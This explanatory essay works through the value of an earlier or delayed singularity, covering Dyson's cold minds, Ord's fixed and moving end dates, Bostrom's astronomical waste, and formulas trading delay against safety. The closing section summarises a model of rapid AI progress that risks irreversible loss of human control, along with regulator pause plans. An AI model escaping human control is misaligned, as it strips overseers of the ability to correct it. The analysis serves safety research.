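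In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever using a finite amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not its material, so future beings could rebuild themselves to run at lower temperatures. At half the temperature, a mind would think at half the speed but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy.

Suppose that a mind lowers its temperature in steps, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting level, and spends an equal time at each. The number of thoughts is proportional to

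1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

which grows without limit. The energy is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

which never exceeds 1.65 times the energy used in the first step. So the thinking can continue forever on a finite store of energy.

The difficulty is waste heat. The heat a mind produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the heat it can radiate falls with the cube, so below some temperature it could no longer cool itself. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind is active for a shrinking fraction of the time but radiates heat all the time.

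Dyson was writing before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space. If that is correct, Krauss and Starkman explain, space would never cool below a fixed minimum temperature, and keeping a mind colder than that would take more energy than it saved. Every thought would therefore need some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. *Scientific Eschatology* agrees that a truly constant cosmological constant would make Dyson's analysis irrelevant.

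Krauss and Starkman think the proposal fails even without a cosmological constant. Something has to wake the hibernating mind, and an alarm clock uses energy and will eventually break. A civilisation with a finite amount of matter has a finite memory, so at some point it must erase old memories to form new ones, and erasing information uses energy. Finally, a finite system can't lose heat forever, because it runs out of lower-energy states to move into.

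Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, defend Dyson's idea for a universe in which dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, weakens over time. If it weakens fast enough, the minimum temperature keeps falling, and hibernation can work. They argue that lower-energy states would also keep becoming available, but admit that this part is speculative. They agree that memory would remain finite, and conclude that life might continue forever even though every individual would eventually die. A mind with a finite memory can have only a finite number of distinct thoughts, so an endless life would eventually repeat them. The basic formula would count each repetition at full value.

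### Calendar years and experienced years

Dyson's cold minds would live for a very long time as measured by an outside clock (calendar time) but experience much less time themselves (subjective time). Dyson supposed that a moment of human consciousness lasts about a second at roughly 300 degrees above absolute zero. At three degrees, the same moment would take 100 seconds, so a mind would experience only ten million years in a billion calendar years. But a fixed store of energy would last the colder mind 10,000 times as long and give it 100 times as much experience.

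Minds could also run faster than ours. If uploaded people thought and felt 1,000 times faster than people with biological brains, they would experience a million years in an era of 1,000 calendar years. In the opening example, with an 80% chance of success and life twice as good afterwards, this raises G from 1,610 to 1,600,010. The factor of 1,000 can be applied to either the value per calendar year or the length of the era, but applying it to both would count it twice.

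Whether faster minds experience more life depends on what kills them. Asteroids would hit at the same rate however fast people thought. If every danger were like that, then at a death rate of 0.07% per calendar year, people could expect to live 1,400 calendar years, and a mind running 1,000 times faster would experience 1.4 million. But if deaths come from what people do, then people who do everything 1,000 times faster will have 1,000 times as many accidents per calendar year. They could expect only 1,400 experienced years, which would pass in about 17 calendar months.

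The same is true of civilisation. Suppose its main danger is the invention of new weapons, and a century of research at today's speed carries a 1% risk of destruction. If researchers worked 1,000 times faster, they would run that risk every five weeks, and civilisation's expected lifespan would fall from 9,950 years to about ten.

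## Does an earlier singularity make the era longer?

An earlier singularity makes the era after it longer only if the era is ended by a danger that arrives on the same date however fast people work, such as an asteroid already on its way. Other dangers arrive after a certain amount of research, so people who work faster meet them sooner.

The argument that speed lengthens the era usually takes this for granted:

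1. The era will end on a particular date.
2. That date stays the same whenever the singularity comes.
3. A year after the singularity is better than a year before it.
4. So if the singularity comes a year sooner, an ordinary year becomes a good one and nothing else changes.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord calls a more general version, covering all kinds of progress, "a standard story within economics". The weak point is the second premise. To see how much depends on it, suppose a year of life is worth 1 now and 2 after the singularity (h0 = 1, h1 = 2), the singularity is ten years away (T = 10), and it is certain to go well (s = 1).

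### If the end date is fixed

Let E be the number of years from now until the end. The era lasts E − T years, so

G = h0·T + h1·(E − T)

If the singularity comes in ten years and the era lasts a century, E is 110 and G is 10 + 200 = 210. If it comes in nine years and E stays at 110, the era lasts 101 years and G is 9 + 202 = 211. The gain is h1 − h0 = 1, because one year is now worth 2 instead of 1. For an era of a billion years, the same change raises G from 2,000,000,010 to 2,000,000,011, which is also a gain of 1.

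So the argument works here, and the era becomes a year longer. That lengthens a century-long era by 1% and a billion-year era by one billionth.

A singularity in nine years rather than ten would add only one good year, even if the era that followed lasted a billion years. The other good years would happen either way. Ord makes a similar point about the agricultural revolution, which happened independently in at least five places. Starting it earlier in one of them would probably have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. A choice affects the whole value of the era only if it decides whether the singularity happens at all.

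The result doesn't depend on the simple two-step shape of the basic formula. If the value of humanity is a curve over time, arriving a year sooner moves the curve one year to the left. The first year's slice disappears, a new slice appears at the end, and everything between them stays the same but happens earlier. Ord therefore gets a gain of

(final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced

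The length of the future doesn't appear in this expression.

The gain from an earlier singularity does depend on the final value per year, which could be low. Suppose civilisation fades slowly until a year is worth only 0.5, and an earlier singularity makes the fading start a year sooner. Then a present year worth 1 is replaced by a final year worth 0.5, which is a loss. If the fading has an outside cause, such as stars burning out, it keeps its original date and the extra year comes at the peak. Ord calls this a temporary advancement and notes that it is the kind of advance considered in Bostrom's 2003 argument that every second of delay loses more than 10^29 potential lives.

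The final value could also be very high. If value per year kept growing by 1% a year for the whole era, it would be about 42,000 after a thousand years, and arriving a year sooner would add about that much. A longer era would then make arriving sooner more valuable even with a fixed end, because value would have more time to grow. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for very long. A civilisation spreading through space might gain resources in proportion to the cube of the time it has been spreading, because the volume of an expanding sphere grows that way. If value grew in the same way, arriving a year sooner would add many years' worth of present life, but only about four parts in a billion of the total value of a billion-year future.

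A risky transition reduces the gain from an earlier singularity. If failure ends everything, arriving a year sooner trades a guaranteed year of present life, worth h0, for a probability s of a better year, worth h1, so the expected gain is s·h1 − h0. With h0 = 1 and h1 = 2, the gain is 0.6 at s = 0.8 and negative below s = 0.5. This assumes that the end date is fixed and that s doesn't depend on when the singularity arrives.

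### If the end moves with the singularity

Now suppose the era lasts D years no matter when it starts, perhaps because a few centuries of research with superintelligence lead to a weapon that nobody can survive. The original formula, G = h0·T + h1·D, then applies, and T appears only in the first term. With a thousand-year era, G is 2,010 if the singularity comes in ten years and 2,009 if it comes in nine.

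The era stays the same length, and there is one less year before it. The loss is h0, which equals 1, whether the era lasts a century or a billion years. The Forethought essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Many possible endings work this way. The essay's examples of fixed endings are the Sun burning out, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. Its examples of moving endings are nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. The last two are less obvious examples than nuclear war, but a civilisation that gets rich sooner could also run out of resources or decay sooner.

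Ord thinks people have overlooked the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever. If the future is endless, there is always more progress to bring forward, so every year is at least as good as it would have been and speeding up seems to have no downside. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, since each year's gains are borrowed from the next year and the debt never comes due. The early singularity writers hoped for endless life, so the future they imagined had no final year in which the loss would appear.

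Someone unsure which kind of ending to expect can combine the two cases. Let q be the chance that the end is fixed. Arriving a year sooner always costs a present year, and it adds a year at the end with probability q, so the expected gain is

q·h1 − h0

With h1 = 2, hastening the singularity is worthwhile only if q, the chance that the end date is fixed, is above 50%. If life after the singularity were ten times as good as now, q would only need to be above 10%. The same formula covers cases where the end moves forward by less than the singularity does, which Ord recommends modelling. For example, if the singularity arriving a year sooner brings the end forward by six months, q is 0.5.

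D drops out again, so the result depends on how much better life becomes and what finally ends it. Ord points out that historians' evidence that progress improves people's lives, however good, doesn't answer the second question. He claims that the usual argument for bringing all progress forward has a gap, but he doesn't conclude that progress is bad or that people would be better off without it.

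### If waiting is dangerous

Both cases so far assume that everyone reaches the singularity safely. Suppose instead that civilisation has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in each year of waiting (μ = 0.001), the rate the *Stern Review* assumed, and that the era still lasts D years from whenever it starts. The chance of getting through T years is about e^(−μT), so

G = h0 × (expected years before the singularity) + e^(−μT)·h1·D

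Reducing T from 10 to 9 raises the chance of reaching the singularity from 99.0% to 99.1%, an increase of about 0.099 percentage points. For a thousand-year era worth 2,000, this adds 1.98 to the expected value, but the lost year of present life subtracts about 0.99, so the net gain is about 1. For a million-year era worth 2,000,000, it adds about 1,981, and the net gain is about 1,980.

Here an earlier singularity makes the era more likely to happen without making it longer, so speed is more valuable when the era is longer. Each year sooner adds roughly μ·h1·D − h0, which is positive only when the era's length D exceeds h0/(μ·h1), or 500 years. If the era is shorter than that, an earlier singularity still lowers the total value.

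Reaching the singularity a year earlier avoids a 0.1% chance of losing everything, so it can't raise the expected value of the future by much more than 0.1%, even if the era that follows lasts a trillion years.

Ord notes an exception to the argument about moving ends. If arriving sooner avoids the risk of the years in between, an advance can be good even when it also brings every later risk forward. He notes that Aschenbrenner's growth model leads to similar conclusions.

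A civilisation that kept facing a 0.1% risk of ending every year would last 1,000 years on average, with or without a singularity. The timing of the singularity wouldn't affect when that civilisation ended, so this case is equivalent to a fixed end with an unknown date, and the gain for D = 1,000 is about 1, as in the fixed case. An expected million years would require an annual risk a thousand times lower. The gain of 1,980 therefore depends on the singularity reducing the risk by that much, and it doesn't apply for someone who rejects the time of perils hypothesis.

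The danger also has to come from the passing of time. Suppose the 1% risk over the ten years comes from a few inventions that researchers must make on the way to superintelligence, such as tools for designing pathogens. If they made the same inventions in nine years, they would run the same 1% risk. The chance of reaching the singularity wouldn't change, and the result would be a loss of about one present year, as with a moving end.

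The risk from natural disasters does depend on how much time passes, but for a typical species it is only about one in a million per year. With μ at that level, arriving a year sooner is worth only 1 if the era lasts a million years, and is a loss if the era lasts less than 500,000 years. The Forethought essay likewise objects to the hope that progress will lengthen the future by protecting people from nature, because there is little natural risk to remove and progress seems to be adding larger risks.

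An earlier singularity is therefore most likely to reduce dangers that people have already created. Countries with nuclear weapons could go to war in any year, whether or not anyone invents anything new, so a shorter wait for superintelligence would mean less risk. But this assumes that superintelligence would end the danger of nuclear war, and that the race to build it wouldn't make such a war more likely.

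### A person and a civilisation

Which case applies to one person depends on what superintelligence could cure. Someone with twenty years to live and a disease that even superintelligence couldn't cure will die at the same time whenever the singularity comes. If it comes in ten years, G is 10 + 20 = 30, and if it comes in nine, G is 31. The earlier singularity makes one more of their twenty years better but doesn't lengthen their life.

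If superintelligence could cure a seriously ill person, the danger of delay is that they die before it arrives. Their own death rate m0 replaces μ, and D is the life they could expect after being cured. They might have a 10% chance of dying each year, a hundred times the rate in the example above, so each year of delay would reduce their chance of reaching a much longer life by about a tenth. An earlier singularity can therefore matter far more to a dying person than to their civilisation.

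All three cases apply to civilisation to some degree. It faces a fixed end in the far future, when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, unless it leaves. It may also face a moving end from its own inventions, and some of today's dangers build up while it waits for the singularity. If the era after the singularity is likely to end within a few thousand years, a moving end seems more plausible than a fixed one, because fatal natural disasters are so rare on that timescale. If civilisation controls its own dangers and lasts for hundreds of millions of years, an outside limit is more likely to determine when the era ends, but starting the era a year earlier would then lengthen it by only a tiny proportion.

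### The shrinking reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space sets another external time limit, because it is steadily moving galaxies out of reach, even for something travelling at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that people could still influence the "affectable universe" and puts its present radius at 16.5 billion light years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion.

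These distances are measured on today's scale, which leaves out the expansion of space. On this scale, the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the volume shrinks by three times that fraction, or 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach move out of reach every year, which is thousands of stars a second.

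According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today. Light leaving us now will never reach them either. Ord estimates that people could only ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies they can currently see.

Longer delays cost more, but on Ord's estimates only very long ones cost much:

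| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be in reach. Delay puts almost the same proportion of galaxies out of reach for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, although slower craft can reach far fewer to begin with (a tenth of the speed means a thousandth of the volume).

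The arithmetic resembles that of dangerous waiting, because losing one five-billionth of the future for certain reduces its expected value as much as a one in 5 billion chance of losing all of it. The shrinking universe therefore has the same effect as adding one in 5 billion to μ, an amount five million times smaller than the 0.1% in the earlier example. Because the loss is a share of the total, it grows with the value of the future. A civilisation that filled billions of galaxies would gain far more from three extra galaxies than it would lose by giving up one year of life on present-day Earth.

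The expansion of the universe matters only if a civilisation lasts long enough to reach distant galaxies. The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, NGC 300, is about six million light years away, so a civilisation that ended within a million years would lose no galaxies to the expansion. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years, and reaching 99% would take 100 billion.

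In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) considers whether the loss of whole galaxies should push humanity towards a "grand strategy of haste", and decides that it shouldn't, because the relative loss is so small. According to the later paper, people could make up for a year's delay by using the time to make their spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster, to improve what they did in each galaxy by the same proportion, or to increase their chance of surviving until departure by a similarly tiny amount. The relative loss is the right measure for choices like these, but not for weighing haste against a cost that doesn't grow with the future, such as this year's taxes.

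Pablo and Leo, editors of the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, suggest that the size of the loss shouldn't be surprising. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so there was little reason to expect its processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. Ord's figure is twice that, which is close for such a rough argument.

All of these numbers are based on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says it is not settled that the acceleration will continue. If it doesn't, these limits might not apply, and there would be even less reason to hurry for the sake of distant galaxies.

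### How much waiting is left

Nobody can bring the singularity forward by more than the time remaining before it. If the era ends on a fixed date and the singularity is ten years away, bringing it forward could add at most 10 × (h1 − h0), or 10. If waiting is dangerous and the era lasts a million years, an immediate singularity would be worth about 19,900 more than one in ten years, or about 1% of the total.

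Recent forecasts suggest the wait is shorter than ten years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

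These dates are much earlier than the ones they gave in August, when even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their dates mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

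In September, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Minimal AGI is roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI within two to three years.

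None of these events is quite the singularity. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that AGI, the first step, was already here, but Legg disagreed. Superintelligence could follow a superhuman AI researcher within months, or it could take years if experiments and computing power limit how fast the AI can improve.

If T is two years instead, speed could add at most 2 with a fixed end, and would subtract up to 2 with a moving one. With dangerous waiting and a million-year era, an immediate singularity would add about 4,000, or 0.2% of the total, a fifth of what it would add with a ten-year wait. Most efforts to hasten the singularity would add much less. Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive, and that even people with unusual influence should expect to advance it by days. Advancing the singularity by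 one day would add about 0.003 with a fixed end, and about 5 with dangerous waiting and a million-year era.

Even if governments can't bring a singularity forward by more than two years, they could still postpone it by fifty. If waiting is dangerous and the era lasts a million years, a fifty-year delay that did nothing to make the transition safer would reduce the expected value by about 97,000, or 4.9% of the total.

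## If the era is very long, does speed or safety matter more?

If the era is very long, safety matters far more than speed on the total view. Speed can still save a large part of the future when waiting is dangerous, but only by making a good outcome more likely, as safety work does.

### How much delay is one point of safety worth?

The case for hurrying looks strongest when delay is measured in lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom imagines a civilisation that has settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and uses its roughly 10^13 stars to power computers. The computers around one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could therefore support 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion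 seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

A more cautious estimate, for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, counts only biological people. If 10 billion of them lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 fewer lives. On either estimate, delay permanently reduces the number of people who could ever live, because the stars burn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses their energy.

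Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed the most urgent goal. An existential catastrophe would lose this entire future, while a delay loses only as much time as it lasts. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom's simplified advice to utilitarians who take the total view is to minimize existential risk.

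The exchange rate between delay and safety follows from the basic formula. Suppose the era ends on a fixed date, D years after the earliest possible launch. An immediate launch has a chance s of going well, and waiting x years would raise the chance to s + Δ. Ignoring the value of life during the wait, the two options are equally good when

(s + Δ)·(D − x) = s·D

which gives

x = D·Δ/(s + Δ)

If s + Δ is close to 1, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about 0.01·D. That is one year for an era of a century, 14 years for an era of 1,400 years and 10 million years for an era of a billion years. The number of lives per second cancels because it multiplies both sides, so Bostrom's conclusion would be the same with ten lives per second as with 10^13.

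A point of safety is worth more when the launch is riskier. Going from a 50% chance to 51% justifies a delay of about 2% of the era, since it improves the odds by a larger proportion. Counting life during the wait also makes delay cheaper. If a year now is worth half as much as a year afterwards, and the extra point makes success certain, the acceptable delay doubles to 2% of the era. (All of this scores a failed launch at zero, which would be wrong if AI successors with good lives took our place.)

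The exchange rate also assumes that waiting is safe. If civilisation has a yearly chance μ of destroying itself before launch, a year's delay costs that fraction of the expected future as well as 1/D of the era. One point of safety is then worth a delay of only about 0.01/(μ + 1/D) years:

| Length of the era | If waiting is safe | If waiting carries a risk of one in a million a year | If waiting carries a risk of 0.1% a year |
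|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | 1 year | 0.9 years |
| 1,400 years | 14 years | 14 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 10,000 years | 10 years |

A typical species faces a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million a year, so asteroids and volcanoes alone would make a 10-million-year wait not worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of at most ten years, however long the era lasts. This is consistent with Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk, because the danger of waiting is itself an existential risk, but it means that following the advice can sometimes require haste.

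### The best time to launch

Suppose that people can choose the launch date. Each year of waiting exposes them to the danger μ, but safety research also reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch, p, at a yearly rate r. If the launch risk starts at p0, the chance of surviving t years and then launching successfully is

e^(−μt)·(1 − p0·e^(−rt))

Waiting another year lowers the chance of getting that far by the proportion μ. It also lowers the launch risk by r·p, which raises the chance of a good launch, 1 − p, by the proportion r·p/(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the gain has shrunk to the size of the loss:

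r·p/(1 − p) = μ

so the best time to launch is when

p = μ/(μ + r)

This rule does not depend on the length of the era, D, because D multiplies the chance of success by the same factor whatever the launch date.

Suppose μ is 0.1%, launch risk starts at 50%, and safety research cuts it by 10% a year (r = 0.105). The best time to launch is after about 38 years, when launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. The overall chance of success is then 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch, and most of the remaining risk comes from the wait. The exact date matters less than avoiding a very early launch. Waiting 20 years gives a 92% chance of success, and waiting 60 gives 94%.

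In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits Damon Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment and Bostrom's 2026 paper with the idea of weighing safety gained against exposure to danger. In general, people should keep waiting as long as safety improves by a larger proportion each year than the danger of waiting takes away. The formula above applies this rule to the case where launch risk falls at a steady rate.

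Changing μ or r can move the date by decades:

| Yearly danger of waiting | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| One in a million | 10% | 0.001% | 103 years | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.14% | 8 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |

If safety progress is slower, it is best to wait longer, but only up to a point. If launch risk fell by just 0.1% a year, the gain from waiting would be no larger than the danger waiting adds, and launching at once with a 50% risk would be about as good as any other option. With no progress, waiting would only add danger.

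The length of the era matters again when life before the launch also counts. If a year now is worth half as much as a year afterwards and the era lasts 1,000 years from whenever it starts, it is best to wait about 44 years instead of 38. If the era lasts 500 years or less, it is best never to launch, because the years of ordinary life are worth more than the risk they carry. For a million-year era, the change is too small to notice.

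Like any case for hurrying because waiting is dangerous, the rule assumes that a good launch ends the danger.

People and governments that face more danger than civilisation as a whole will want to launch sooner. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch once the risk from launching fell to 8.7%, even if the rule for humanity was to wait until it fell to 0.9%. An individual's yearly chance of dying becomes higher still with age, which is why Bostrom (2026) finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting for people alive now.

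### When faster science brings danger forward

The length of the era matters much more when hurrying has benefits of its own. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. A year of science makes future people about 0.25% richer and a little healthier. But it also makes a dangerous period start a year earlier, one in which terrorists or governments can engineer deadly viruses. In the main version of the model, that period ends only when something like transformative AI changes the world. Ordinary science doesn't affect when that happens, so faster science makes the dangerous period longer.

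Clancy bases the estimate of the danger on a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting near-term events, and half were experts on the risks. They still disagreed greatly after months of debate. Clancy calculates that engineered pandemics would kill an extra 0.002% of people a year on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.04% on the experts'. Science would do more harm than good only if that figure exceeded about 0.13 to 0.15%, so faster science is beneficial on both estimates when Clancy counts only these deaths.

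Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future after the dangerous period. In the version of the model with more realistic health gains, the net benefit of a year of science works out at about 0.03 years of the present world's wellbeing. The superforecasters' estimates imply a one in 625,000 yearly chance of extinction during the dangerous period. An extra year of it would cancel the benefit if the future were worth about 0.03 × 625,000, or 19,000 years of the present world's wellbeing. A simpler version of the model gives science larger benefits and so a higher threshold:

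| Whose forecast | Yearly chance of extinction | Value of the future above which a pause is better (years of present wellbeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 |

If the world's population and wellbeing stay as they are now, whether to continue or pause science depends on how long the future lasts, because today's income and health are not part of what extinction would destroy. If the future lasts 50 years, both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts favour continuing. If it lasts 1,000 years, the superforecasters' forecasts favour continuing, but the experts' favour a pause. If it lasts a million years, both favour a pause.

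Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said that a population of around 10 billion would last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecast is a serious argument against faster science, but the superforecasters' forecast probably isn't. However, in Clancy's model, people ten times richer have about 2.2 times as much wellbeing a year, so they would reach the same threshold in less than half the time.

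Clancy still favours faster science. Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because experts who worried about one kind of catastrophe also worried about unrelated ones, such as asteroids. Even if the experts are right, scientists may already have made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would come too late. Faster science might also bring defences sooner. With even odds on each of these last two possibilities, there is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

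Even a 6% chance could decide the question for anyone who expects a very long future. Multiplying it by the experts' risk estimate gives an extra extinction risk of about one in 70,000. That would outweigh the benefits of a year of science if the future were worth more than about 2,100 years of present wellbeing. Clancy acknowledges that large losses in the 6% of cases could outweigh the benefits, but declines to do this calculation because it takes the model too far from historical experience. The calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely. If the future is long, those cases could easily matter more than the gains in income and health.

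### Can speed shorten the dangerous period?

The main argument that faster progress can itself improve safety comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The paper starts with a world where the yearly existential risk depends only on the level of technology. If each level is dangerous for as long as people remain at it, moving through the levels faster reduces the total risk.

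Suppose civilisation needs 100 years to get through a dangerous range of technology, at a risk of 0.1% a year, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of survival is about 90%. If progress were twice as fast, it would need only 50 years, and its chance of survival would be about 95%. The danger might rise faster at first, so people at the time could mistakenly conclude that acceleration was making survival less likely.

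In this model, stopping technological progress would eventually be fatal, because a constant yearly risk adds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back enough times, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

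The argument works only if the risk eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In one version, civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving forever, but that chance falls to zero if technology speeds up enough and the safety measures don't. A race to build more capable AI could have a similar effect if safety research didn't speed up with it.

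Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let governments respond to the risk. As in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, richer societies give up more consumption to reduce it. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible in their model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough that even unlimited wealth would bring limited wellbeing. Economists' usual estimates meet this condition.

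In a simulation where the risk of catastrophe is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, civilisation has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain for such a large acceleration. Ord estimates that advancing all progress by a year takes about a year's work by everyone alive, so the jump would take about ten years of the whole world's work. Safety research could be a better use of that effort if it could reduce the total risk by even one percentage point.

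Thorstad objected that consumption caused the risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, whereas people mostly fear technology. In the newer model, technology raises the risk directly. But that model still includes the assumption that a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety. Without that assumption, only giving up consumption altogether prevents catastrophe in the model. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, catastrophe might similarly be unavoidable if larger economies were much more dangerous and research was running into steeply diminishing returns.

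Competition between countries is a more serious problem. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, argued that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and would do so no matter how rich they were. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner makes the best possible choices, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

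They also distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. The danger from launching superintelligence is mostly of the second kind. As before, if each invention carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same at any speed. To allow for other cases, they make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed also halves the time taken, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk therefore stays the same when ζ is 1, falls by about 29% when ζ is 0.5, and doubles when ζ is 2.

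A good policy response can make speed safer, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether ten laboratories are doing risky work or a hundred. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a brief acceleration would reduce the total risk for any ζ below 5, once governments had begun giving up consumption for safety. But they warn that this result overstates the benefit when each laboratory has to buy its own precautions. AI developers who skip safety tests to finish first would be an example of ζ above 1, because hurrying makes each step more dangerous.

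In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, and richer but less safe beyond it. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it doesn't show that any particular technology, such as superintelligence, should arrive as soon as possible. For example, speeding up vaccines while delaying the launch of a dangerous technology could be safer than speeding up both.

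### Waiting when safety research may not work

The launch rule requires knowing how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. In the example with a 50% launch risk and a 0.1% yearly danger of waiting, a 38-year wait raises the chance of success from 50% to 95% if safety research works as well as assumed. If the research achieves nothing, the same wait lowers the chance to about 48%. Even someone who had to commit to the full wait in advance should therefore choose it if they thought the research had more than about a 4% chance of working.

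Waiting becomes more dangerous once powerful AI systems are in use. Gan models a period of rapid AI progress, using figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The danger comes partly from running the current system and partly from each step to a stronger one. A slower developer takes the same steps but runs each system for longer. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings also protect later systems.

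As in the launch rule, a month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained reduces later risk by more than the pause adds. Near the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all future danger, and the early models are not yet very dangerous, so pausing is worthwhile. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous and so little progress remains that pausing for safety research at the usual rate adds more risk than it removes.

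Gan's main question is what a regulator can promise without knowing how well safety research works. In the scenario, the regulator wants to keep the danger below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year, because a rival might catch up. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

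Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer spends the first year on safety alone, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original path of progress with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. At the full assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

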